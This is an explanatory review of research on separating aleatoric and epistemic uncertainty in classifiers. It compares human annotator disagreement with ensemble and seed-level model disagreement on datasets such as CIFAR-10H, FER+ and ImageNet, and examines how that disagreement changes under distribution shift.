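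Disagreement among annotators can't distinguish a picture that fits none of the labels, such as a radio, from a blurred picture of a cat. If people split 80 to 20 over the blurred picture, three annotators will fail to all agree 48 percent of the time, although it does show a cat. Wang and Aitchison assume that competent annotators disagree only when no label fits, but the borderline pictures in CIFAR-10H don't support that assumption.

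The other weakness is that people don't choose at random when one wrong label is much closer than the rest. In *Fi-ImageNet-1k*, Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues (2026) found 655 ImageNet test images that show something outside all thousand classes. One, labelled "electric ray", shows a small fish called a Denison barb. In 358 of them, the object is a close relative of the labelled class, such as another breed or a nearly identical instrument. People checked these pictures when ImageNet was built and accepted the wrong labels, so an input that fits no label can look undisputed.

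Classifiers may also be confident about inputs unlike their training data. Wang and Aitchison trained a small network on two clusters of artificial points. The network was almost certain everywhere except near the boundary between the clusters, even far from any training example. After they added training examples with no valid label, it became uncertain away from the clusters.

They then did the same with CIFAR-10, using shrunken ImageNet pictures as the examples with no valid label. To measure the effect they used AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). Here it is the probability that a randomly chosen unfamiliar picture gets a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen ordinary one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect detection gives 1. The extra training raised the AUROC from 0.89 to 0.95 for pictures of textures and from 0.90 to 0.97 for house numbers. (The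 ImageNet pictures were an imperfect choice, because many show dogs, birds or trucks, which do have a CIFAR-10 label.)

Textures and house numbers look nothing like the CIFAR-10 categories, and they are much easier to detect than Rozumnyi and colleagues' pictures. When Rozumnyi and colleagues set the threshold to accept 95 percent of ordinary ImageNet pictures, every combination of classifier and detector they tried also accepted at least 51 percent of the pictures from outside the classes.

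### What a "none of these" option changes

If annotators can answer "none of these", they can all agree that a radio is neither a cat nor a dog instead of splitting between the two labels. But they then have to decide what each label covers, and they may disagree about that.

In *E-Waste-Bench*, Lobandi, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) asked people to sort photographs of data-centre hardware into 24 classes or "none". On 1,057 pictures that two people labelled, the labels matched 74 percent of the time. In 15 percent of cases one person named a part and the other chose "none", and in 11 percent they named different parts, so more than half of the disagreement was about whether any class applied. People would probably disagree less on ordinary pictures of this kind, because the team deliberately included many that their labelling models had disagreed on.

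"None" is also an unreliable answer on ImageNet. *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers* (2026) found that about 5 percent of the pictures in 625 of the classes have no valid label. Volkov and colleagues relabelled all 50,000 test images and left 2,597 (5.2 percent) without a class. Their annotators had marked only 474 of these "no ImageNet-1k class" and the rest "uncertain". Rozumnyi and colleagues re-examined the 474 with more evidence. They confirmed that 205 had no ImageNet class, found a valid ImageNet object in 197, and could not settle the other 72.

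A high share of "unknown" answers doesn't mean that people disagree, either. *Credal Concept Bottleneck Models for Epistemic-Aleatoric Uncertainty Decomposition* tests its aleatoric estimate on restaurant reviews, where annotators judged the food, service, ambiance and noise, and 52 percent of their answers were "unknown". With DistilBERT as the underlying model, the estimate had a rank correlation of 0.74 with the share of "unknown" answers, which the paper counts as tracking disagreement. But if a review never mentions noise, every annotator may answer "unknown", in which case they agree completely. On the other two datasets, the same model's estimate had lower correlations with annotator disagreement, at 0.41 for hate speech and 0.18 for emotions.

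### Splitting a model's uncertainty into two parts

To tell disputed inputs from unfamiliar ones, a system needs two measures of uncertainty. The usual way to get them is to train several networks and compare their answers. Let p⁽ᵐ⁾ be the label probabilities from network m, one of M networks, and let p̄ be the average over all of them. Then

H(p̄) = (1/M) Σ H(p⁽ᵐ⁾) + (1/M) Σ KL(p⁽ᵐ⁾‖p̄)

The left side is the predictive entropy of the whole ensemble. The first term on the right is the average entropy of the individual networks, which researchers usually treat as aleatoric uncertainty. The last term measures how far the networks' predictions are from their average, and researchers treat it as epistemic uncertainty. With two networks, this term is the Jensen–Shannon divergence. The equation is exact and follows from writing out the KL divergence.

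Suppose two networks classify a picture as cat or dog:

| Probability of "cat" from each network | Predictive entropy | Average entropy | Disagreement between networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 and 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0 |
| 0.90 and 0.60 | 0.56 | 0.50 | 0.06 |
| 0.99 and 0.01 | 0.69 | 0.06 | 0.64 |

The average prediction is 50-50 in both the top and bottom rows, so predictive entropy doesn't distinguish them. In the top row, each network has learned to predict 50-50, as it might from thousands of blurry images. In the bottom row, each network confidently predicts a different answer, which could happen if training didn't determine the answer.

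The method is limited because the total uncertainty can't exceed 0.69 with two labels. The more uncertain the individual networks are, the less room there is for disagreement between them. If a strange picture makes every network answer 50-50, the formula attributes all the uncertainty to the picture and none to the lack of training data.

### How well does the split work on ImageNet?

Mucsányi and colleagues tested 18 ways of estimating uncertainty on ImageNet, all built on the same pretrained network. They checked whether each estimate followed the entropy of the ImageNet-ReaL labels, which they took as the true aleatoric uncertainty. To test for epistemic uncertainty, they checked whether the estimate was higher on corrupted images, which reduced the network's accuracy by 27 percent.

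Almost all the methods had a rank correlation of 0.37 to 0.46 with label entropy. The exception was the Mahalanobis method, which was uncorrelated with label entropy but was the best at detecting corrupted pictures.

This is weaker evidence than it looks that disputed pictures and unfamiliar ones are separate groups. The team had tuned the Mahalanobis method on corruptions of the same strength, and its advantage vanished when they made the corruption one step stronger. DDU, which also relies on closeness to the training data, was the worst detector, with an AUROC of 0.675.

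Twelve of the methods produce several predictions per picture, so the team could split their entropy with the formula above. The rank correlation between the two parts was between 0.78 and 0.99, although they should measure different things. On CIFAR-10 it was at least 0.93 for eleven of the twelve methods. The average entropy was almost always better than the disagreement term at detecting corrupted pictures, even though the disagreement term is the part meant to respond to unfamiliar inputs. The disagreement term also followed label entropy fairly well, which the average entropy is meant to do.

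Some correlation is unavoidable because ImageNet has fewer ambiguous pictures, which should also make a network more uncertain about them. To estimate the size of this effect, Mucsányi and colleagues correlated human label entropy with each method's epistemic term (from a related formula) and got at most 0.45. On CIFAR-10, the highest value was 0.39.

These are among the few figures that bear directly on whether pictures people disagree about are also less familiar to a model, and they suggest a moderate link. But they depend on the models' own estimates of epistemic uncertainty. If ambiguity inflates those estimates, the real link is weaker than the correlation of 0.45 implies. Noise in the human labels would instead make the link look weaker than it is.

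### Can correlated estimates still be right?

A correlation of 0.78 is well above 0.45, so Mucsányi and colleagues concluded that the split had failed. De Jong and colleagues reply that correlation is the wrong test. If ambiguous pictures are rarer, two accurate estimates have to rise and fall together. A better test is to change one source of uncertainty and see whether the estimate of the other stays the same.

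They did this in two experiments. In one, they trained networks on different amounts of data, from 1 to 100 percent of the training set in the main tests. A smaller training set should raise epistemic uncertainty and leave aleatoric uncertainty unchanged. In the other, they shuffled the labels of a growing share of the pictures, which should raise aleatoric uncertainty and leave epistemic uncertainty unchanged.

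For an ensemble trained from scratch on ImageNet, the disagreement term passed the test but the average entropy didn't. The disagreement term's correlation with the loss of accuracy was 0.97 when smaller training sets caused the loss and only 0.015 when shuffled labels did. The average entropy responded to shuffled labels as it should, with a correlation of 0.999, but it also changed with the size of the training set, with an absolute correlation of 0.95.

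The two estimates were harder to separate when the team fine-tuned networks for CIFAR-10 from the same pretrained weights, because both responded strongly to both changes. Mucsányi and colleagues also started from a pretrained network on ImageNet, which may explain why the two parts of their uncertainty estimates were so hard to tell apart.

De Jong and colleagues acknowledge that the experiments don't show that the disagreement term can sort individual pictures. Each correlation compares averages over a whole dataset at a few settings, and correlations between averages can easily be close to 1. Shuffled labels are also a crude substitute for human disagreement.

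### Disputed faces and unfamiliar faces

Inoshita and Ueno (2026) wanted a system that reports an ambiguous facial expression as ambiguous but rejects a picture it isn't equipped to judge. In *Interpretable Uncertainty Routing Separating Emotion Ambiguity from Distribution Shift*, they fine-tuned five copies of DINOv2, a large pretrained image network, on FER+ with hard labels. FER+ has the advantage of real votes from people on each picture of a face.

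They tested the split on 3,563 faces with ten votes each. They measured human disagreement as the share of people who did not choose the most popular emotion. For the shift test, they damaged the same faces in eleven ways, including adding noise, blurring the picture and covering its centre. They also trained a single network on the vote shares for comparison.

| Measure of uncertainty | Rank correlation with human disagreement | AUROC for detecting damaged pictures |
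|---|---|---|
| Average entropy of the five networks | 0.657 | 0.587 |
| Disagreement between the five networks | 0.586 | 0.599 |
| Entropy of one network trained on vote shares | 0.671 | 0.526 |

The average entropy follows human disagreement better than the disagreement term does, by more than chance would explain. But the disagreement term also follows human disagreement closely, and the two are almost equally poor at detecting damage, so the separation is slight. Inoshita and Ueno emphasise the disagreement term's AUROC of 0.699, averaged over five kinds of damage at the highest strength.

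The correlations with human disagreement are much higher than the 0.2 to 0.35 that other researchers found on CIFAR-10H with hard labels. This is possibly because people disagree about many more of the faces than of the CIFAR-10H images, so the amount of disagreement covers a wider range.

The network trained on vote shares matched human disagreement about as well as the ensemble but detected damage at close to chance level. Inoshita and Ueno take this as a reason to prefer the split. But the comparison isn't quite fair, because it is between one network and an ensemble of five. In a similar comparison, the confidence of a single network trained on hard labels had an average AUROC of 0.547, so most of the ensemble's lead probably comes from having more networks. An ensemble trained on vote shares might detect damage just as well, but Inoshita and Ueno didn't try one.

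They also report that their system keeps 1.8 times as many ambiguous faces as one that uses a single network's confidence (18 percent versus 9.8 percent) when both reject 70 percent of the damaged pictures. Rejecting pictures at random would keep 30 percent of the ambiguous faces. The disagreement term was higher for a damaged picture than for an ambiguous undamaged face only 42 percent of the time. The five networks therefore tended to disagree more about familiar faces that people dispute than about damaged ones.

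Damaging a picture is an awkward way to make it unfamiliar because it also removes information. People would probably disagree more about a blurred or half-covered face, but nobody asked them to label the damaged copies. Mucsányi and colleagues have the same problem, and use the human labels only for the two mildest levels of corruption because people might label more heavily corrupted images differently.

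Pictures that aren't faces avoid this problem. Annotators marked 176 pictures in FER+ as "not a face", and on these the average disagreement term rose from 0.104 to 0.232, with an AUROC of 0.754. That AUROC is much better than the one for the damaged faces, and it fits the idea that people can agree about an input unlike the model's training data. On another 81 pictures marked "unknown", the average entropy rose from 0.245 to 0.555. Inoshita and Ueno give only one of the two measures for each group, so we can't tell whether the other also rose.

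The disagreement term barely distinguished RAF-DB, a different collection of faces, from FER+ (AUROC 0.538). Inoshita and Ueno consider this desirable because the two sets of faces are similar once they are converted to the same grey-scale format. But the ensemble's accuracy was about 86 percent on FER+ and 71 percent on RAF-DB, so its error rate roughly doubled with little change in the disagreement term. Some of the errors on RAF-DB may occur because the two sets of annotators used the labels differently.

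### The opposite result on the same faces

In 2019, Ghandeharioun and colleagues found a much clearer separation between the two terms on FER+. They split the entropy in the same way, but used Monte Carlo dropout on one network instead of using five networks. The average entropy correlated with human disagreement at 0.301, while the epistemic term's correlation was −0.027, not significantly different from zero.

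Together with the turned and brightly lit faces, this suggests that their epistemic term picked out faces that were strange to the network but not to people. But a poor estimate would also have a correlation near zero, as with DEUP on CIFAR-10H. Their network used fixed features from an earlier task, and dropout affected only the small classifier on top. When Inoshita and Ueno tried a different sampling method on fixed features, the epistemic estimates did not respond to damage at all, so they switched to training whole networks.

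The training labels could also explain part of the difference. Ghandeharioun and colleagues trained on the vote shares, so the network could learn directly that people split evenly over a face. Inoshita and Ueno trained on the majority label, which a single vote can flip when a face is disputed. Separate networks might then learn different answers for similar faces, and human disagreement would appear as disagreement between networks. Neither study tested this explanation.

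*Uncertainty Decomposition via Cyclical SG-MCMC and Soft-label Learning for Subjective NLP* reports a weaker result for text. When the models learned from soft labels, the rank correlation between aleatoric uncertainty and annotator disagreement was 0.49 on the validation data and 0.34 on the test data. These correlations use averages for 23 emotion categories, not individual texts, and the 95 percent interval for the validation figure runs from 0.10 to 0.78.

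### Is disagreement the right yardstick for aleatoric uncertainty?

All these tests assume that human disagreement measures aleatoric uncertainty. Vasilakes and colleagues accept this assumption only after setting aside the annotators' reliability and confidence, and *Revisiting Active Learning under (Human) Label Variation* does not treat label variation as wholly signal or wholly noise. Giving people more information about pictures they found uncertain provides a more concrete reason to doubt the assumption.

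Besides the pictures marked as having no class, Rozumnyi and colleagues re-examined 2,123 ImageNet pictures that earlier annotators had marked "uncertain". Their own annotators could consult a description from GPT-5.4, reverse image searches, the original label and examples of similar classes. Two people judged each picture independently, and a third joined them to discuss any disagreement. They identified an ImageNet class in 765 pictures and an object outside the ImageNet classes in 450, and left 908 unresolved. With the extra information, they settled 57 percent of the pictures. Much of the earlier annotators' uncertainty was therefore epistemic.

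Disagreement may also arise because individual annotators are inconsistent. In the hardware study by Lobandi and colleagues, annotators who saw the same picture again about 200 tasks later chose a different class 16 percent of the time, while two different people disagreed on 26 percent of pictures. If the two samples of pictures are comparable, more than half of the disagreement between people could arise even if everyone had the same labeling habits. Some of that will come from real hesitation over hard pictures, and some from slips.

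If votes partly reflect people's ignorance, a link between human disagreement and a model's epistemic uncertainty isn't always a failure to separate the two kinds of uncertainty. A fish that few people can name is probably also rare in the training data. The annotators may then disagree with each other, and so may the networks, because both have had too few examples of it. An expert or more labelled examples could resolve both disagreements.

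## Do equally accurate models part ways where people do?

Equally accurate models do, to some extent, disagree where people do. In the most direct test so far, Singh and Pakrashi found that eight image classifiers gave conflicting answers about three times as often on pictures people disagreed about as on other pictures. But the classifiers still agreed on most of the disputed pictures. Other experiments show that models disagree far more on data unlike their training data, including some that people find easy.

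### What training leaves open

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) gave this problem its usual name in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. They call a training procedure underspecified if it can produce many different models that do equally well in ordinary testing, on new data from the same source as the training data. Arbitrary choices determine which of these models a developer gets. One such choice is the random seed, which sets things like a network's starting values and the order of its training examples.

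One of their examples is a forecast of an epidemic:

dI/dt = β(S/N)I − I/D

Here I is the number of infected people, S the number who can still catch the disease, N the population, β the rate of transmission and D the average number of days that people stay infectious. At the start, nearly everyone can still catch the disease, so infections grow at a rate of β − 1/D, and we can estimate only that difference from early case counts. A disease with β = 1.1 and D = 1 and one with β = 0.2 and D = 10 both grow at 0.1 per day. But at its peak, the first would infect 0.4 percent of the population at once, and the second 15 percent. Even if doctors agreed about every early case, the data wouldn't determine how large the outbreak would get.

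If several models of similar accuracy give different answers for an input, training has not settled the answer. Researchers call this disagreement predictive multiplicity or the Rashomon effect. *Model Agreement via Anchoring* (2026) notes that it can happen even when the models learn from the same dataset, because training is partly random.

Models can disagree about many single inputs and still have almost the same accuracy. Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*, trained a small network 60,000 times on CIFAR-10, changing only the seed. Jordan estimates that the networks' accuracy on new pictures of the same kind varied with a standard deviation of 0.033 percentage points. Yet 36.2 percent of the networks got one test picture right, and 60.7 percent got another right. For the first picture, there is a 46 percent chance that one of two randomly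 chosen networks is right and the other is wrong. Errors on different pictures are almost independent, so the differences between networks largely cancel out in their overall accuracy.

The share of networks that choose a label also behaves like a probability. If 30 to 40 percent of networks call each picture in some group a cat, then about 30 to 40 percent of the group are cats. People might still agree on every picture, because the group could consist of obvious cats and obvious dogs that are hard for this kind of network. CIFAR-10H has people's votes for all of these pictures, so researchers could compare the votes directly with Jordan's runs.

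### Eight models and two sets of votes

Singh and Pakrashi made a smaller comparison of this kind. They took eight pretrained networks (three ResNets, three EfficientNets and two MobileNets) and trained them further on hard labels, using the official labels for CIFAR-10 and majority votes for FER+. They then compared the networks' answers with the human votes on 10,000 CIFAR-10H pictures and 3,572 FER+ faces. They counted people as divided if even one annotator dissented, and the models as divided if even one of the eight gave a different label.

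| | CIFAR-10H | FER+ |
|---|---|---|
| People agree, models agree | 3,310 (33.1%) | 815 (22.8%) |
| People agree, models split | 255 (2.6%) | 186 (5.2%) |
| People split, models agree | 5,044 (50.4%) | 1,195 (33.5%) |
| People split, models split | 1,391 (13.9%) | 1,376 (38.5%) |

On CIFAR-10H, the models disagreed on 21.6 percent of the pictures that people disagreed on and 7.2 percent of those that people did not. On FER+, the rates were 53.5 and 18.6 percent. In both datasets, the first rate is about three times the second.

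If the models disagreed about a picture, people probably did too. People disagreed about 84.5 percent of the 1,646 CIFAR-10H pictures that the models disagreed about, compared with 64.4 percent of all CIFAR-10H pictures. On FER+ the figures were 88.1 and 72.0 percent. But agreement among the models is weak evidence that people agree, because the models were unanimous on 78 percent of the CIFAR-10H pictures that people disagreed about.

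Singh and Pakrashi conclude that model disagreement is a poor guide to human ambiguity, stressing that the models agreed and people did not on 50.4 percent of CIFAR-10H pictures. But that figure could not have been much lower. People split on 6,435 pictures and the models on only 1,646, so even if people had also split on every picture that split the models, the figure would still be 47.9 percent. If the two kinds of split were unrelated, it would be about 53.8 percent. The observed figure is a little over halfway from no relation to the strongest relation possible. For FER+, the same calculation gives 40.5 percent for no relation and 28.2 percent for the strongest, and the observed 33.5 percent is again a little over halfway.

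The networks also differed in accuracy. The two MobileNets, for example, scored 93.0 and 95.1 percent on CIFAR-10H. A single weaker network can misclassify an image on which the other seven agree, so some of the splits may reflect its mistakes.

Singh and Pakrashi also computed rank correlations with the entropy of the human votes:

| Measure | CIFAR-10H | FER+ |
|---|---|---|
| Predictive entropy of a single model | 0.24 to 0.35 | 0.42 to 0.55 |
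| Entropy of the eight models' votes | 0.315 | 0.421 |
| Average predictive entropy of the eight models | 0.363 | 0.572 |

Counting the models' votes was less informative than averaging their predictive entropies, and on FER+ it was no better than using one of the weaker single models. This is partly because all eight models agree on 83.5 percent of CIFAR-10H pictures. The entropy of their votes is zero on every one of those pictures, and these ties keep its correlation with human entropy from rising much above 0.65.

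An average confidence above 0.95 did not guarantee that people agreed, either. In CIFAR-10H, 84 percent of pictures exceeded this threshold, and human disagreement on them averaged 0.057 on a scale from 0 to 1. The overall average was 0.075, so disagreement on the remaining 16 percent averaged about 0.17. A reviewer who received only the remaining pictures would see ones about three times as disputed as the rest, but would miss most of the pictures with any dissent.

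Results on other data vary. The clearest overlap is in *Validating Political Position Predictions of Arguments* (2026), where agreement among people and agreement among models both fell sharply on ambiguous items. *Hesitation is defeat?* (2025) reports a much weaker link. The spread of a deep ensemble's predictions had a correlation of only about 0.16 with disagreement over the label, while Monte Carlo dropout gave a correlation more than twice as high.

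### How many of the 5,044 pictures are ambiguous?

A single dissenting vote out of about 51 is weak evidence that a picture is ambiguous. Even if every picture in CIFAR-10H were clear, accidental errors in 2 percent of votes would leave only about 36 percent of pictures with unanimous labels (0.98^51), almost exactly the observed share.

This is an illustration, and the match doesn't show that people slip 2 percent of the time or that every picture is clear. If slips at that rate were the only cause of dissent, average human disagreement would be about 0.04 on the scale from 0 to 1, but it was 0.075. *Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited* (2021) estimates that about 5 percent of the labels in CIFAR-10H are wrong. If those mistakes were spread evenly, people would be unanimous on only 7 percent of pictures. Much of the dissent must therefore fall on a minority of pictures.

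A simple mixture fits both figures. Suppose that 90 percent of the pictures are clear and people mislabel them 1.8 percent of the time, while on the other 10 percent about a third of people choose a different label. Then 36 percent of pictures would be unanimous and 5 percent of labels would be wrong. The other 64 percent of pictures would count as disputed, but 54 of those 64 percentage points would come from clear pictures that somebody mislabeled. The real pictures surely don't fall into two distinct groups, and other mixtures would fit as well.

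Singh and Pakrashi's own results suggest that most of the disagreement is slight. They report that most CIFAR-10H pictures with any disagreement fall well below the average of 0.075. With about 51 votes per picture, a picture falls below that average only if at most two people dissented. Most of the models gave the wrong label on just 8 of the 5,044 pictures where the models agreed and people did not. The models probably missed nothing important on the large majority of these pictures.

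Fewer pictures count as having disagreement when the definition is stricter. *Eliciting and Learning with Soft Labels from Every Annotator* cites an earlier analysis that found high disagreement on only around 30 percent of the pictures. *CROWDLAB* (2022), which tests ways of combining votes from several annotators, calls the agreement in CIFAR-10H unrealistically high for a typical labelling project, because the pictures are easy.

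Unanimity also becomes less likely as the number of voters grows. With a slip rate of 2 percent, 82 percent of clear pictures would be unanimous among 10 people, but only 2 percent would be among 200 people. Comparing unanimity among 51 people with unanimity among eight models is therefore misleading. In the mixture above, eight randomly chosen people would be unanimous on about 78 percent of pictures, not far below the models' 83.5 percent. Researchers could check this estimate by drawing eight of the real votes for each picture.

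Slips can't explain the FER+ result in the same way. Each face has at most ten votes, so if people slipped 2 percent of the time, at least 82 percent of clear faces would be unanimous, but only 28 percent of the faces were. FER+ is therefore the better evidence that models can agree where people really disagree. On the 1,195 faces where models agreed and people did not, the models' most common answer matched the majority label 91 percent of the time, compared with 64 percent on faces where both models and people disagreed among themselves.

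Unanimous votes can also hide uncertainty. *Eliciting and Learning with Soft Labels from Every Annotator* points out that if every annotator thinks one label is 51 percent likely and another is 49 percent likely, they will all choose the first.

### Why models can agree on disputed items

Well-trained models can all assign the same label even to an ambiguous picture. If people split 60 to 40 between cat and dog, and the labels of similar training pictures split the same way, every network that learns these odds will predict "cat".

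Real networks estimate the odds with error, which is larger where they have fewer training examples. The table shows how often eight networks would disagree if their errors were independent and followed a bell curve. The standard deviation of the error in the log odds is 0.2 in the first column and 2 in the second. These values are made up to show the pattern.

| People's votes | Many similar training examples | Few similar training examples |
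|---|---|---|
| 52 to 48 | 97% | 99% |
| 60 to 40 | 16% | 99% |
| 95 to 5 | 0% | 44% |

Whether the networks disagree depends on both how evenly people are split and how much can be learned about the input from the training data. If the training data contain many examples similar to the input, the networks disagree only when people are almost evenly split, but if there are few, the networks often disagree even when 95 percent of people give the same answer.

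*Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) measures how much next-token predictions differ between language models trained with different seeds. The models converged faster and more reliably on frequent tokens than on rare ones, for which they had fewer training examples. Late in training, the larger models' predictions converged again, but the smaller models' did not. Rare words are not necessarily ambiguous to readers, so these results are evidence about what training leaves undetermined, not about human disagreement.

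Singh and Pakrashi attribute the models' confident agreement to hard labels, which don't show whether people would disagree. They also suggest that the correlations are higher on FER+ because its training labels came from majority votes. But people disagree more on FER+, and a wider range of disagreement usually raises a correlation, so the majority-vote labels may not be the reason.

Training on hard labels explains the models' confidence better than it explains their agreement. A network trained on soft labels would also answer "cat" every time for a picture on which the votes split 60 to 40, but with less confidence. In Pavlovic and colleagues' experiments with re-annotated digits, soft labels made training more consistent from one run to the next. Training on human votes may therefore make models' outputs reflect human disagreement better while making the models less likely to disagree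 with one another.

Shared pretraining can also produce agreement. Singh and Pakrashi's networks were all pretrained before they were trained on CIFAR-10, and if they had learned similar features, they would tend to label an ambiguous picture the same way. D'Amour and colleagues provide some evidence for this. They trained 50 copies of one ResNet from scratch on ImageNet, and fine-tuned 30 copies of a larger network, BiT, from the same pretrained starting point. On average, a pair of ResNets disagreed on 16.0 percent of test pictures, and a pair of BiT networks disagreed on 6.4 percent.

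The BiT networks were also more accurate, which limits how much they can disagree. But they disagreed less even relative to their error rates. Pairs of ResNets disagreed on about 66 pictures for every 100 that a single network got wrong, and pairs of BiT networks on about 46. D'Amour and colleagues didn't vary the starting point on its own, so network size and the amount of pretraining data may account for some of this difference.

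Similar architectures could have the same effect, but comparing different families didn't reveal more of the human disagreement. Singh and Pakrashi isolated the disagreement between the three families, and its correlation with human disagreement on CIFAR-10H was only 0.174. All three families are convolutional networks, so a comparison with a very different design might give a different result.

A language model can also give consistent answers to an ambiguous programming task. *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence* (2026) removed details from programming tasks so that each description allowed more than one reading, then asked language models to write ten programs per task. On one benchmark, all ten programs behaved the same way for 50 to 73 percent of these tasks, depending on the model. A developer who relied on conflicting programs to find unclear instructions would therefore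 miss at least half of them. Each set of ten programs came from a single model, and such programs are likely to be more alike than programs from separately trained models.

### Would the agreement survive a shift?

Models that agree on ordinary test data can disagree much more on a different kind of data. D'Amour and colleagues also tested their networks on ObjectNet, a collection of photographs of familiar objects in varied settings and arrangements. The table gives the average share of pictures on which two networks disagreed.

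| | ImageNet, same categories as ObjectNet | ObjectNet |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet, trained from scratch | 24.5% | 50.9% |
| BiT, pretrained | 9.4% | 25.3% |

Disagreement more than doubled in both cases. Most of the increase accompanied a rise in errors, as the ResNets' accuracy fell from 75.9 percent on ImageNet to 25.9 percent on ObjectNet. The ResNets disagreed on 69 pictures for every 100 mistakes on ObjectNet, close to the 66 on ImageNet.

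*Agreement-on-the-Line* (2022) describes a more general pattern of this kind. On many shifted datasets, networks' accuracy on the new data rises in a straight line with their accuracy on the original data. Where this holds, agreement between pairs of networks follows the same line, even if their architectures differ. Researchers can therefore use agreement to estimate accuracy on new data without labels for that data. *Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line* (2024) adapts the method to large pretrained models. Agreement on the original test set thus helps predict how much models will agree after a shift, but not which inputs they will disagree about.

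Models with nearly equal accuracy on ordinary tests can also differ more in overall accuracy when the test data shifts away from the training data. Jordan trained 1,000 networks on ImageNet with different seeds. The standard deviation of their estimated accuracy was 0.034 percentage points on pictures like the training data and 0.257 points on ImageNet-Sketch, a set of drawings. Jordan found similarly large increases on two other shifted sets and says the reason is unknown.

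The newest test, on speech recognition, shows a much larger effect. In *Fairness Beyond a Single Run*, Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy (2026) fine-tuned the same pretrained speech model six times on 460 hours of audiobook recordings. The share of words the models got wrong differed between the best and worst runs by only 0.04 percentage points on new audiobook recordings, but by 8.57 points on Common Voice, a more varied collection of speech. The run that did best on audiobooks did worst on Common Voice.

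Training on 960 hours of more varied speech reduced the differences between runs but didn't remove them. More data alone doesn't seem to explain this, because going from 100 to 460 hours of clean speech made the runs vary more on the main measure, which compares error rates between ethnic groups. Variety may matter more than quantity, but with six runs per setting, Ginjala and colleagues couldn't reliably separate the two effects.

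*Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift* (2023) found that performance varied very little between seeds for five kinds of model on three tabular datasets. Models with similar overall performance can still disagree about individual rows, as Jordan's 60,000 networks did about individual pictures.

None of these tests included repeated human labels for the shifted data, so they can't show directly whether people disagree with each other on the same unfamiliar inputs as models do. In some cases that seems unlikely. D'Amour and colleagues say that people do not find shifts like ObjectNet's challenging, yet pairs of ResNets disagreed on half of the pictures.

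In another example, D'Amour and colleagues trained 100 versions of BERT to judge how similar two sentences are, and all of them did about equally well on the standard test. They then had each version compare "a doctor is walking" with "a woman is walking" and "a man is walking", and did the same for other professions. The correlation between the scores and the share of women in each profession was as high as 0.7 in some versions and only 0.3 in others. People would have no trouble understanding any of these sentences, but the training data did not determine how much a model should rely on stereotypes.

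On FER+, Inoshita and Ueno's five networks tended to disagree more about familiar faces that people dispute than about damaged copies of faces. The networks shared a pretrained starting point, which may have made them respond similarly to the damage. A better test would collect about 50 human votes per picture on a set like ObjectNet, train networks from several different starting points, and compare human and network disagreement on each picture.
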